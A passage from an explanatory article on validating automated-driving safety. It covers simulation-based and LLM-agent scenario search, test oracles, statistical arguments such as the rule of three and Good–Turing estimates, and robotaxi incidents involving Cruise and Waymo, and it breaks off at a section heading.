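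STPA can expose this gap because it compares each action with the losses to be prevented, whereas HAZOP compares it with the specification. But the analysts still have to think of the context, such as a deer on the road, before they can ask what happens if the car does not brake for it.

ISO included a section on STPA in an annex to the 2021 draft. According to *UniSTPA* (2025), researchers have also used the method to generate test scenarios, but most studies analyse separate modules of a driving system rather than end-to-end models.

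### Searching in simulation

In a simulator, engineers can vary the position and speed of every road user and run thousands of tests overnight. The simplest approach is to pick the values at random. This covers the range of conditions well, but most of the scenarios are harmless.

An optimisation method concentrates on dangerous scenarios by giving each test a score. In *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles*, Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) score each test by how the automated car and one other vehicle interact. If the two do not collide, the score is the negative of the smallest distance between them, so a near miss at 1 m scores −1. If they collide, the score is half their relative speed, so an impact at 10 m/s scores 5. A genetic algorithm then searches for higher-scoring scenarios over many generations.

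Such a search can easily return hundreds of versions of the same crash, so Javanmardi and colleagues group the scenarios by the angles between the vehicles at the most dangerous moment and keep good examples from different groups.

The search can find crashes that no engineer expected, but it looks only for closeness and impact speed. It tests the car against an existing requirement, which is not to hit the other vehicle. An engineer may find a missing requirement afterwards, when investigating a crash shows that the software did everything its specification required.

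In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how much a directed search adds by testing the planning software in version 7.0 of Baidu Apollo, an open-source system for level 4 driving. They worked out from its code how the planner switches between situations such as following a lane and waiting at a stop sign. They combined these switches with manoeuvres by one other vehicle and used a genetic algorithm to vary the manoeuvres. In 20,635 tests, they recorded 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown.

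They also ran SafePlanner and three simpler versions of it for nine hours each. Purely random testing found four distinct bugs, 40% of SafePlanner's total, and nothing new after the third hour, while SafePlanner was still finding bugs in the seventh. Leaving out either the structured scenarios or the genetic algorithm reduced the total by 30%. The numbers are small and seem to come from one run per method, so part of the difference could be luck, but luck is a weaker explanation for random testing stalling so much earlier.

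Some of the causes look like insufficiencies of specification, though Kim and colleagues classify them as errors of configuration, design or optimisation. In one, the planner stops the car at a stop sign by placing an imaginary wall in front of it, which only the stop-sign routine can remove. If the car recalculates its route just after its front has crossed the line, the planner switches to ordinary lane following, so the wall stays in place and the car never moves again. Apparently no one had specified what should happen to the wall when the planner makes this switch.

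In another, the planner allowed a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes were at most 3.8 m apart. The measured distance was 3.88 m, so the car stayed in its lane, did not alert the driver, and never reached its destination. In a third case, the car hit a stopped vehicle that it had reliably detected from about 20 m. It could have stopped in about 6.5 m, but software that smooths the ride prevented full braking. Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes, and those problems disappeared.

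The tests included only one other vehicle, which travelled in the same direction as the car, so the search could not have found a problem with pedestrians stepping out from between parked vans, however long it ran.

### Edge cases written by AI agents

Language models might widen the search because they can propose situations instead of only varying numbers. In October 2026, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander tested this idea in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*. Edge cases are rare situations near the limits of the ODD.

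The test system is a simulated robot, not a car. It has to visit numbered tiles along the wall of a circular room in ascending order without hitting obstacles. Nothing else in the room moves. The robot senses its surroundings with seven lidar beams, none of which points backwards, and it learned to navigate by trial and error.

The process runs in a loop:

1. A language model reads descriptions of the room, the robot and the requirements, and writes four layouts of tiles and obstacles that should be difficult.
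2. A second language model criticises the layouts, and the first one revises them.
3. The simulator runs each layout 50 times, because the robot does not always act in the same way.
4. If the robot completes 45 runs or fewer, has more than 24 collisions or visits less than 75% of the tiles on average, the first model writes similar layouts. Otherwise, it has to produce something different from the recent ones.

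The framework flags a layout as area 3 when the robot violates a safety requirement in the simulation. The requirements can include a minimum distance from obstacles, a limit on visits to wrong tiles and a time limit. Engineers then work out what caused the failure, which moves the layout to area 2. To move the layout to area 1, they retrain the robot or add a safeguard.

This rule checks whether a layout is hazardous but not whether it was previously unknown. Two of the three worst layouts were versions of the same idea, a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point. The original led to 144 collisions and two timeouts in 50 runs, and the refined version to 89 collisions and 15 timeouts. The refined version hardly counts as a new discovery. The rule also classes every layout without a violation as "known safe", even if no person has ever looked at it.

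Hodge and colleagues generated 512 layouts with the agents and 512 with each of two random generators. They compare how often the robot failed, but do not report how many layouts ended up in area 3. The robot completed 82.0% of runs in random layouts with one to ten obstacles, and 79.6% in those with five to ten. It completed fewer runs and collided more often in the agents' layouts, but it failed in about a fifth of runs even when the layouts were random.

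The comparison also favours the agents because they usually chose ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximum for each, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit. A crowded room is harder to cross however the obstacles are arranged. Random layouts that always had ten obstacles and 20 tiles would have shown more clearly whether the agents' ideas made the difference. The agents also covered a narrower range of layouts than the random generators, and Hodge and colleagues recommend using both. The two language models tested were small enough to run on a laptop, so the experiment is a poor guide to what the strongest current models could find.

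When obstacles boxed the robot in, it either kept trying to get out until its time ran out or pushed an obstacle aside. The paper's requirements do not cover what a trapped robot should do, such as stop and call for help. The simulator recorded these cases as timeouts and collisions, which are failures to meet existing requirements, so people had to work out that the robot could not recognise when it was stuck.

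### Road tests and customers' cars

On a real road, other road users can do things that nobody programmed. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed testing experts at nine companies in six countries. Most of these companies use simulation for large numbers of tests and for dangerous situations, then move on to test tracks and public roads. One interviewee warned that scenarios created by optimisation or AI can be unrealistic. None of the interviewees reported an established way to decide when a set of scenarios is complete enough. Estimating how much remains undiscovered is also hard.

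Road tests can reveal missing requirements, partly because a test driver can take over when the car is about to do something unsafe, without needing a written rule to justify it. Song and colleagues recommend adding scenarios from such interventions, and from vehicle logs, to later tests.

The main drawback of road testing is that test cars seldom encounter rare situations. Some failures also occur once and do not recur under the same conditions, which makes their causes hard to find. Still, Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for reducing the amount of road testing and found none that could fully replace it.

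Field monitoring covers far more driving than any test fleet, and customers use cars in ways that test drivers may not. It can therefore reveal missing requirements that engineers overlooked in every earlier search, though by then the public is already exposed to the risk. The manufacturer also learns only what the cars record or what people report. One engineer whom Song and colleagues interviewed had trouble getting complete logs from vehicles in other regions, and restrictions on moving data across borders can make this harder.

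### The test-oracle problem

Every automated test needs a rule, called a test oracle, for deciding whether the outcome was acceptable. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes deriving the expected outcome automatically as an unsolved problem that still requires people to define the oracle.

Suppose an automated car stops in a narrow street because it is unsure how to pass roadworks. An ambulance comes up behind it and cannot get through. The car hits nothing, so a simulator that checks only for collisions will report no problem, even if the search produces exactly this scene.

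The results from SafePlanner suggest that a test oracle that checks only for collisions can miss most hazardous behaviours. Kim and colleagues checked for collisions and for cars that stood still too long, failed to reach their destination or failed to complete an emergency stop. Of the 520 hazardous behaviours they found, 407 belong to categories that involve no collision, so a collision check alone would have missed at least 78% of them in the same 20,635 tests.

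Even these broader checks do not test whether the car is blocking an ambulance. If the car blocked one for less than the time limit, it would pass the test. If it blocked one for longer, the report would show that the car had stopped, but not that an ambulance was waiting behind it.

An oracle is a kind of specification, so it can have the same gaps as the requirements, especially if the same team writes both. More computing power does not close these gaps, because even a search that runs a million tests will pass every dangerous scene that its oracle does not cover.

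Oracles can draw on sources outside the development team, such as traffic law. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) reconstructs real crashes in simulation and checks whether a driving system based on the open-source software Autoware follows California's traffic rules, such as stopping at a red light and yielding at intersections. A check based on the duty to give way to emergency vehicles could catch the blocked ambulance. But the law leaves much open, including how fast a car should pass a parked van.

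Human reviewers can object to a scene without having a rule for it. But they cannot watch 20,000 recordings closely, so someone has to select which ones they see, and a recording of a car simply waiting at roadworks is unlikely to be selected. Complaints do not depend on such a selection. Ford drivers who were surprised that their cars did not slow down identified a problem without any oracle. However, complaints come only after a car is in use, and an ambulance crew may not know which company to contact.

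The reply is partly right, because once someone has pointed out the blocked ambulance, engineers can write a check for it and apply it to every stored test without more driving. But until someone points it out, those tests count as passes even if an ambulance was blocked.

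## Can testing show how much unknown risk is left?

At some point, a development team has to stop searching and decide whether its car is safe enough to release. ISO 21448 provides two concepts for this decision. An acceptance criterion is the level of risk that the team treats as reasonable, such as one severe injury in a given number of driving hours. A validation target is a value that the team uses to argue that the car meets the criterion, such as a distance that test cars must cover without an incident.

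*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, by Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, points out that ISO 21448 allows a team to assess every risk qualitatively, although most of the standard's example criteria are quantitative. Quantitative criteria are attractive for unknown hazards because statistics can sometimes estimate how often something nobody has seen yet will happen.

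### Setting the acceptance criterion

ISO lists four established principles for justifying a criterion:

- As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP): developers reduce the risk until further measures would no longer be reasonable.
- Positive risk balance: the system has to prevent more harm than it causes.
- GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good": the system has to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones.
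- Minimal endogenous mortality: the system must not add noticeably to the death rate of the age group least likely to die.

BMW chose a positive risk balance, measured against human drivers. Werling and colleagues explain the calculation with invented accident figures for manual driving in motorway traffic jams: 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours. The rate of severe or fatal injuries is then 150 per billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The automated system has to do better than this by some safety factor *k*, which must be greater than 1:

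*k* × (system's injury rate) < (human drivers' injury rate)

The same condition applies separately to deaths and to injuries of any severity. Restricting the ODD can make the target stricter, because human drivers may also have fewer accidents in the easier conditions.

Werling and colleagues leave out collisions that other road users cause by misconduct and that the system cannot prevent. This seems reasonable when another driver hits the car from behind in a traffic jam. In city driving, though, a team applying the rule would have to decide whether a pedestrian who steps out from between parked vans is guilty of misconduct, and that decision would affect its results.

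An average can also improve while one group of road users becomes less safe. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* treats a reduction in net statistical harm as only a starting point. ISO partly addresses this objection by also requiring that no known scenario pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users, but this requirement does not cover scenarios that nobody has identified.

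ISO's worked example concerns automatic emergency braking. The system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If the vehicles in a country drive 700 billion km a year and have 350,000 such collisions, the limit is one false braking per 2 million km. Betschinske and colleagues note that this limit is strict because most false braking does not cause a collision, but also lenient because emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision. In an example from *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2022), the results vary drastically with the factors a team considers.

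### The rule of three

Suppose that hazardous events occur independently of one another at a constant average rate of *r* per kilometre. The probability of driving *n* kilometres without one is

P(no events) = e^(−*rn*)

If test cars have driven *n* kilometres without an event, the team can ask how high the rate could be before such a clean record becomes implausible. With 5% as the limit of plausibility:

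e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

The team can state with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/*n*, because a car with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing this record. ISO's example uses the same formula.

To show with 95% confidence that an event occurs at most once per 100 million km, the cars have to drive 300 million km without one. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 50 km/h day and night would need almost seven years. ISO's example uses 67% confidence, which lowers the distance to about 110 million km, while 99% would raise it to 460 million. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard does not require a particular confidence level.

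A car that meets the target can also fail the test. If its true rate is one event per 200 million km, half the target rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 million km without an event. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a rate about 28 times lower than the target. The team can plan a test that allows one event, but this requires about 470 million km. The team has to choose this option in advance, because extending a failed test until the record looks better would give unsafe cars extra chances to pass.

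In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) uses a similar rule of testing for three to ten times the distance at which one critical mishap would be acceptable. If that distance is 100 million miles, the test could take a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Werling and colleagues call this problem the "approval trap". In their traffic-jam example, showing a rate of ten deaths per billion hours would take 300 million hours of driving without a death, or 9 billion km at an average of 30 km/h. A draft of ISO/TS 5083 nevertheless suggested that level 3 systems need about as much road testing as current level 2 systems. Betschinske and colleagues find that targets derived in the usual way would not be feasible at the higher levels of automation, so the amount of road testing suggested in the draft could not confirm them by itself.

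The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. The 100-car fleet would cover about 3.7 million km a month. If the manufacturer released new software every month and counted only the driving done with the current version, it could never show a rate lower than about one event per 1.2 million km.

### Ten common hazards or a thousand rare ones

Development teams fix the problems they find in test drives instead of only counting them. How much this reduces the risk depends on how the risk is spread across triggering conditions. Suppose two cars each have a hazardous event every 100,000 km on average. Car A has 10 triggering conditions, each occurring once per million km. Car B has 1,000, each occurring once per 100 million km.

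The team drives both cars 10 million km and fixes each condition the first time it occurs. If every fix works and creates no new problem, the probability that a given condition in Car A has not yet occurred is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so the team has almost certainly found all ten. For Car B, the probability is e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%. The team has fixed about 95 of Car B's conditions, but about 905 remain, and a hazardous event still occurs about every 110,000 km.

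| Distance driven | Car A: risk remaining | Car B: conditions remaining | Car B: risk remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million km | 37% | 990 | 99% |
| 10 million km | less than 0.01% | 905 | 90% |
| 100 million km | practically none | 368 | 37% |
| 300 million km | practically none | 50 | 5% |

Even after 300 million km, Car B would have an event about every 2 million km. Reaching the target of one event per 100 million km would take roughly 690 million km.

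The example follows one in Koopman's 2018 slides, in which one car has 100 kinds of "surprise", each occurring every 100 million miles, and another has 100,000 kinds, each occurring every 100 billion miles. After a billion miles, the first car's developers have seen each kind about ten times. The second car's developers have seen only 1% of the kinds, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if rare events together make up a large share of the total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving until something fails, fixing it and repeating the process.

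This argument shows what would happen if road hazards had a heavy tail, but not that they do. Koopman put a question mark after the term in the slides. Koopman's more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, is much firmer and describes the number of edge cases as practically infinite. Many of them are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, if a pedestrian is holding the pole of a stop sign, a car may proceed once the pedestrian has let go and crossed, but if a construction worker is holding up the sign, the car has to wait until the worker turns it round.

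The example is too optimistic because it assumes that every fix works, and Koopman warns that retraining a model on a known problem sometimes fails. It may also be too pessimistic because it treats every condition as separate. A car that learned to brake for any large object in its lane would be safer around deer, sofas and fallen loads, even if the team had encountered only one of them.

Real cars probably have a few common problems and many rare ones. If so, progress in testing is fast at first and much slower once the common problems are fixed, so fast early improvement is poor evidence that little risk remains.

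### The Good–Turing estimate

A team does not know in advance whether it has Car A or Car B, but its own records can help it find out. The team can use the number of events that have appeared exactly once to estimate the total frequency of all events that have not yet appeared. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this method while breaking the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

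Let condition *i* occur at the rate *r*ᵢ. The probability that it does not occur in *n* kilometres is e^(−*r*ᵢ*n*). The expected total rate of all the unseen conditions is therefore

*U* = Σ *r*ᵢ e^(−*r*ᵢ*n*)

The probability that the condition occurs exactly once is *r*ᵢ*n* e^(−*r*ᵢ*n*), so the expected number of conditions that occur exactly once is

*N*₁ = Σ *r*ᵢ*n* e^(−*r*ᵢ*n*)

Each term in the second sum is *n* times the matching term in the first, which gives

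*U* = *N*₁ / *n*

The team can estimate the rate of events from unseen conditions by dividing the number of conditions met exactly once by the distance driven, without knowing how many conditions exist or how common each one is. After 10 million km, Car B should have met about 90 conditions exactly once (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.905). This gives an estimate of one event from an unseen condition about every 110,000 km, which matches the true remaining rate. Chance would typically move the count up or down by about nine. For Car A, the expected count is 0.005, so the estimate would almost certainly be zero.

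The team has to keep recording a condition after fixing it. If they log only the car's mistakes and fix each one immediately, no condition can appear twice. Car A's record would then contain ten conditions, each seen once, and the estimate would be one event per million km even though almost no risk remains.

Underestimating the remaining risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. A hazard that occurs every 10 million km on average has a 37% chance of not appearing in a test of that length. If it does not appear and is the only hazard left, the estimate will be zero. The estimate also gives only a total, so it cannot show how many conditions the risk comes from or how severe the consequences would be.

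*STADS* (2018) applies the method to software testing with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. When the tests have exposed no errors, it uses the estimate as an upper bound on the risk of undiscovered ones. The bound covers only errors that the generated inputs could reach. Test fleets have a similar limit, since driving only in cities reveals little about the risk from deer. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to machine learning by also counting situations that have appeared, but too rarely for the model to handle them reliably.

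The mathematics assumes independent samples from one unchanging distribution, and *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) analyses the estimator's accuracy under that assumption. Driving fits the assumption badly, because test cars can meet the same conditions repeatedly and traffic changes over time. For example, if test cars pass the same roadworks every day for a week, they may record one unusual layout 50 times. That layout then adds nothing to the number of conditions seen once, even though the fleet has explored very little that is new.

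The estimate also depends on how engineers record events. They have to recognise that an event was hazardous, so the test-oracle problem applies here too, and decide whether two events had the same cause. For example, "deer at dusk" and "deer at night" may each appear once if recorded as separate conditions, which raises the estimate. Recording both as "animal" may reduce the number of conditions seen once to zero.

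A software update weakens the estimate further, because the counts describe the old version. The new version may fail in situations that the old one handled and engineers therefore logged as normal driving. Teams can replay recorded sensor data through the new software, which Betschinske and colleagues describe as common practice. But a replay has to be validated, and it may not be valid if the manufacturer changes or moves a camera. It also cannot show how other drivers would have reacted if the car had behaved differently.

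The calculations are still useful despite these objections. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, accepts Koopman's point that the assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong. It still defends calculating under ideal conditions, because a safety claim that fails even under those conditions is clearly too optimistic. For example, someone might claim that an aircraft will have fewer than one accident per billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting that claim would take 3 billion hours without an accident, so the limited flying before certification adds almost no support.

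### How complete is a scenario database?

Many teams collect scenarios in a database and test the car on them. To judge whether the database is complete, researchers usually sort the endless variety of traffic into a limited number of categories and check whether it covers each one.

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) used a neural network to group recordings of highway traffic into categories. It then applied a method by Hauer and colleagues that estimates how many recordings are needed to see every category, much like estimating how many packets of collectable cards someone has to buy to complete the set.

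By the rule of three, a team needs about 300 recordings for a 95% chance of seeing a category that makes up 1% of traffic. For the same chance of seeing all of 100 equally common categories, it needs about 760, because any one of them could still be missing. Real categories differ in frequency, so the researchers estimate the number of recordings needed by simulating the collection many times.

An imaginary category of scenario, with a chosen frequency, stands in for the unknown ones. If it makes up one in 100,000 scenarios, the team needs at least 300,000 recordings to be 95% sure of having seen it. A database of that size supports the claim that no category of that frequency is missing, but a thousand rarer ones could still be missing, as with Car B.

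The result also depends on how finely the network sorts the recordings. With more categories, the recordings in each are more alike, but the team needs more data to call the set complete. If the only category were "driving", any database would count as complete.

Such a network can also miss unknown scenarios because it assigns every recording to the nearest existing category, even if the recording resembles none of them. Its input consists only of the positions and speeds of vehicles, so it cannot distinguish two scenes with the same traffic, even if one has a deer by the road. Another approach describes scenarios with tags chosen by experts, but Roßberg and colleagues point out that it cannot detect scenarios for which there is no tag.

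*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) proposes separate measures for how well a database covers the recorded driving and how well it covers the ODD. The distinction is useful because a database may contain everything in the recordings but lack what the recordings missed. Betschinske and colleagues add that more data may never close this gap if a team collects it the wrong way. They also found no published thresholds for sufficient coverage.

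Accident statistics offer an independent check on the hazard analysis. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception, mentions a US list of pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles. Under certain assumptions, the remaining 0.6% could be used to bound what the analysis has missed. One assumption is that only reported crashes matter. Another is that data on crashes caused by people also apply to automated cars, which seems doubtful because automated cars can fail in ways that people don't. In the SafePlanner tests, for example, the planner waited forever behind an imaginary wall.

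### Getting more evidence from less driving

The most direct way to shorten a test is to count something more frequent than injuries. In an annex, ISO breaks down the acceptable rate of harm, *A*, as follows:

*A* = *R* × P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severity)

*R* is the acceptable rate of a hazardous behaviour, such as braking without cause. The three probabilities are the chances that the behaviour occurs where it can do harm, that nobody controls it, and that the result is severe enough to count. Suppose these are 1/10, 1/5 and 1/2, so one false braking in 100 causes such harm. If the limit for harm is one case per 100 million km, the car may brake falsely once per million km, and the rule of three requires 3 million km of driving instead of 300 million.

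Putze and colleagues find several problems with this calculation. It considers only one behaviour, although several may lead to the same harm, and their combined risk must stay within the limit. In their example, an automated car behind a lorry with sheets of ice on its roof may follow too closely because its sensors cannot detect the ice properly, or swerve dangerously because engineers specified a poor evasive manoeuvre. Both can cause the same injuries, so engineers have to add the two risks. The probabilities also depend on the car. A system that can only operate behind another vehicle will follow lorries more often than one designed to favour empty lanes, so figures from human driving may not apply.

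Their own version adds up the risk from every combination of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event. This corrects the arithmetic, but it assumes that harm arises only from combinations someone has identified. For example, the total leaves out the risk from ice on lorries if the team has never thought of it.

Betschinske and colleagues assessed this breakdown along with nine other approaches. In one of them, engineers measure how often the car's software wrongly predicts a collision, which is the usual cause of unnecessary braking. These false predictions may be much more common than unnecessary braking, so measuring their rate takes less driving. The engineers must also know how often a false prediction leads to braking, and figures from an older car may not be valid for the new one.

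Extreme value analysis uses near misses to estimate how often collisions happen. In studies of ordinary driving, the method required much less driving distance than the rule of three and its estimates agreed with accident statistics, but the estimates depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness to a collision.

Sequential testing lets a team evaluate results as they arrive, so the team does not have to start again after every event. However, at 99% confidence, sequential testing can shorten the minimum test distance only if the team accepts at least a 92% chance of rejecting a car that is as good as the team hopes to prove.

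Bayesian statistics combines test results with a prior, an assumption made before testing about which rates are plausible. The rule of three corresponds to a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible. With Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative, the factor of 3 falls to about 1.9, so 190 million km would be enough instead of 300 million. This reduction comes entirely from the prior, which gives more weight to very low rates. Betschinske and colleagues rightly conclude that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less driving.

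Werling and colleagues reduce the test data needed by testing the parts of a car separately. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a lidar and a radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the camera never misses the pedestrian, the lidar misses once and the radar misses twice. Allowing for the small sample, the estimated chances of a miss are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops, 100 times as many encounters.

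The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that one encounter in 10,000 involves something that all three sensors fail to detect, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a heap of snow. The true failure rate would be at least nine times the estimate, and a test of 1,000 encounters would have only about a 10% chance of including such a case. Werling and colleagues describe independence as an assumption for a first analysis, and their framework has a later step for dependent failures. Missing requirements are a particularly awkward source of dependence because, if the specification omits deer, engineers have no reason to make any of the three sensors detect them.

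To estimate the risk of the whole system, BMW's framework calculates an injury rate for each hazard scenario. For brief events, this is the frequency of the scenario multiplied by the probabilities of a hazardous response, a collision and an injury. Suppose another car cuts in sharply once every ten hours, the system reacts too late once in 100,000 times, half of these late reactions end in a collision, and 1% of the collisions cause a severe injury. The result is 5 × 10⁻⁹ severe injuries per hour, about 3% of the human rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ in the earlier example. For serious risks, engineers replace these simple estimates with detailed models and many simulated drives, then compare the total with the acceptance criterion.

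A scenario missing from the list adds nothing to the total, however dangerous it is. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that no method they know of can claim to identify every hazard. They describe scenarios by their consequences, which makes omissions less likely. The team has to consider what happens if the car brakes too late in a traffic jam, but does not yet have to list rain, glare and every other possible cause. The narrow ODD also helps. BMW's system works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and the version in their example hands over to the driver in rain and before roadworks. After release, the manufacturer monitors the cars and can switch the function off on certain stretches of road if its model turns out to be wrong.

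### Events that nobody counts

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of events that a team recognises as hazardous. If the team recognises only a fraction *q* of them, the limit on the true rate becomes 3/(*qn*). In the SafePlanner tests, a collision check alone would have caught at most 22% of the hazardous behaviours. If the same share applied on the road, 300 million km without a collision would show only that hazardous behaviour occurs no more than once per 22 million km. For something the team never recognises, such as blocking an ambulance, *q* is zero and no amount of driving gives a limit. The Good–Turing estimate has the same weakness, since a car could block 50 ambulances without adding any conditions to the count.

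Injuries are harder to overlook than hazardous behaviours. If a car keeps hitting pedestrians who step out from between parked vans, the injuries will appear in the statistics even if its engineers consider its speed correct. A very long record without injuries is therefore also some evidence that the specification is sufficient. But this test takes hundreds of millions of kilometres, and most ways of shortening it count behaviours, scenarios or sensor errors that engineers have already listed. Even an injury count can miss harm. If the car delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death is unlikely to appear in the car's accident record.

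A specification can also be incomplete even when events are rare. If a requirement is missing for a situation that arises once per billion kilometres, a test of 300 million km has a 74% chance of never encountering it. The team could correctly conclude that the car meets its target of one event per 100 million km while the requirement is still missing.

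## What have robotaxis on public roads revealed?

Robotaxis, which drive with nobody at the wheel, have now covered distances like those required in the previous section. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven more than 270 million miles (430 million km) this way by June 2026, though with many versions of its software. Its cars have also broken some well-known traffic rules. US companies must report safety defects to NHTSA, so some engineering details of these cases are public.

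Such a case can have three kinds of cause. Nobody may have foreseen the situation, engineers may have known the rule but specified it badly (for example, by letting another rule override it), or the car may have failed to meet an adequate specification. Under ISO 21448, the first two can both be insufficiencies of specification. The difference between them still matters, because searching for unknown scenarios helps mainly with the first.

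### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street. The impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, ran her over and stopped. Then it started to pull over with the woman still beneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with serious injuries.

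Cruise's software could respond to a collision by staying put or by clearing the lane. Cruise told NHTSA in its recall report that November that the car should have stayed put, but its collision detection software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. By that account, the car did not behave as specified. The specification probably had a gap too, because misclassifying the collision was enough to set the car moving. The car apparently did not have to check for a person underneath first, which a human driver who had just hit someone would be expected to do.

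Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. It had driven about 5 million driverless miles by then. A test of that length would have had a 5% to 39% chance of revealing the problem, so this case fits the argument about rare hazards fairly well.

The software fix took about five weeks, but nobody learned whether it worked in driverless service. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before driverless service had resumed. The DMV also accused Cruise of not disclosing at first that the car had started moving again, and Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators. The monitoring that ISO 21448 calls for after release depends on operators reporting what they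 find.

### Stopped school buses

When a US school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and remain stopped, so developers could learn of this scenario without first encountering it on the road.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove round the front of it near children getting off. A media report about the event prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

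Waymo gave the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had features for staying out of the way of priority vehicles, including city buses and school buses. These features did not cause the behaviour until a software release on 20 August changed how the car predicts other road users' intentions. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

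This looks like a known rule that engineers specified badly. Staying stopped and keeping clear are both sensible requirements, but the car could prioritize keeping clear over staying stopped, and Waymo's fix changed that priority. The conflict resembles the one in SMIRK, where a requirement to reject unfamiliar images undermined the requirement to detect every pedestrian.

A routine test with a stopped school bus, repeated often enough for each release, should have had a good chance of exposing this behaviour. The scenario, in which a car wrongly determines that it is in the bus's way, could still be called unknown, but it was not rare. Waymo knew of 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, or about one for every 1.2 million miles at the two million miles a week that NHTSA gives for the fleet. Perhaps schools were on holiday while Waymo was testing the August release, but Waymo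 did not explain in the filing how the behaviour got through testing.

Waymo detected an instance through its own monitoring on 22 September, traced the cause in October, and had fixed all affected cars by 17 November. The Austin school district found the problem separately when it reviewed its stop-arm camera footage after the Atlanta case. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, but the footage showed 20 violations since the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. If some of these happened in August or early September, a release that reached most of the fleet only in mid-September may not explain them all.

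The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were boarding and leaving buses. Waymo declined because it considered its recent fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By mid-January the district had counted 24 illegal passes, according to School Transportation News. The pace had slowed since the autumn, which is consistent with Waymo's claim of "material improvement" in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, but the period included the Christmas holidays.

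One of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistance agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. These details come from NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped.

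The car may have done what its designers intended, which was to stop and ask a person when unsure. The specification was insufficient if one mistaken answer should not be enough to send the car past a stopped bus. In December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had asked when a Waymo car may pass a stopped school bus, what criteria the car and the remote agent apply, and whether Waymo believed its approach complied with the law. Without the answers, an outsider cannot tell whether the rule was bad or somebody failed to follow a good one.

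On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 cars to determine whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has found the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March.

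### Closed freeway lanes

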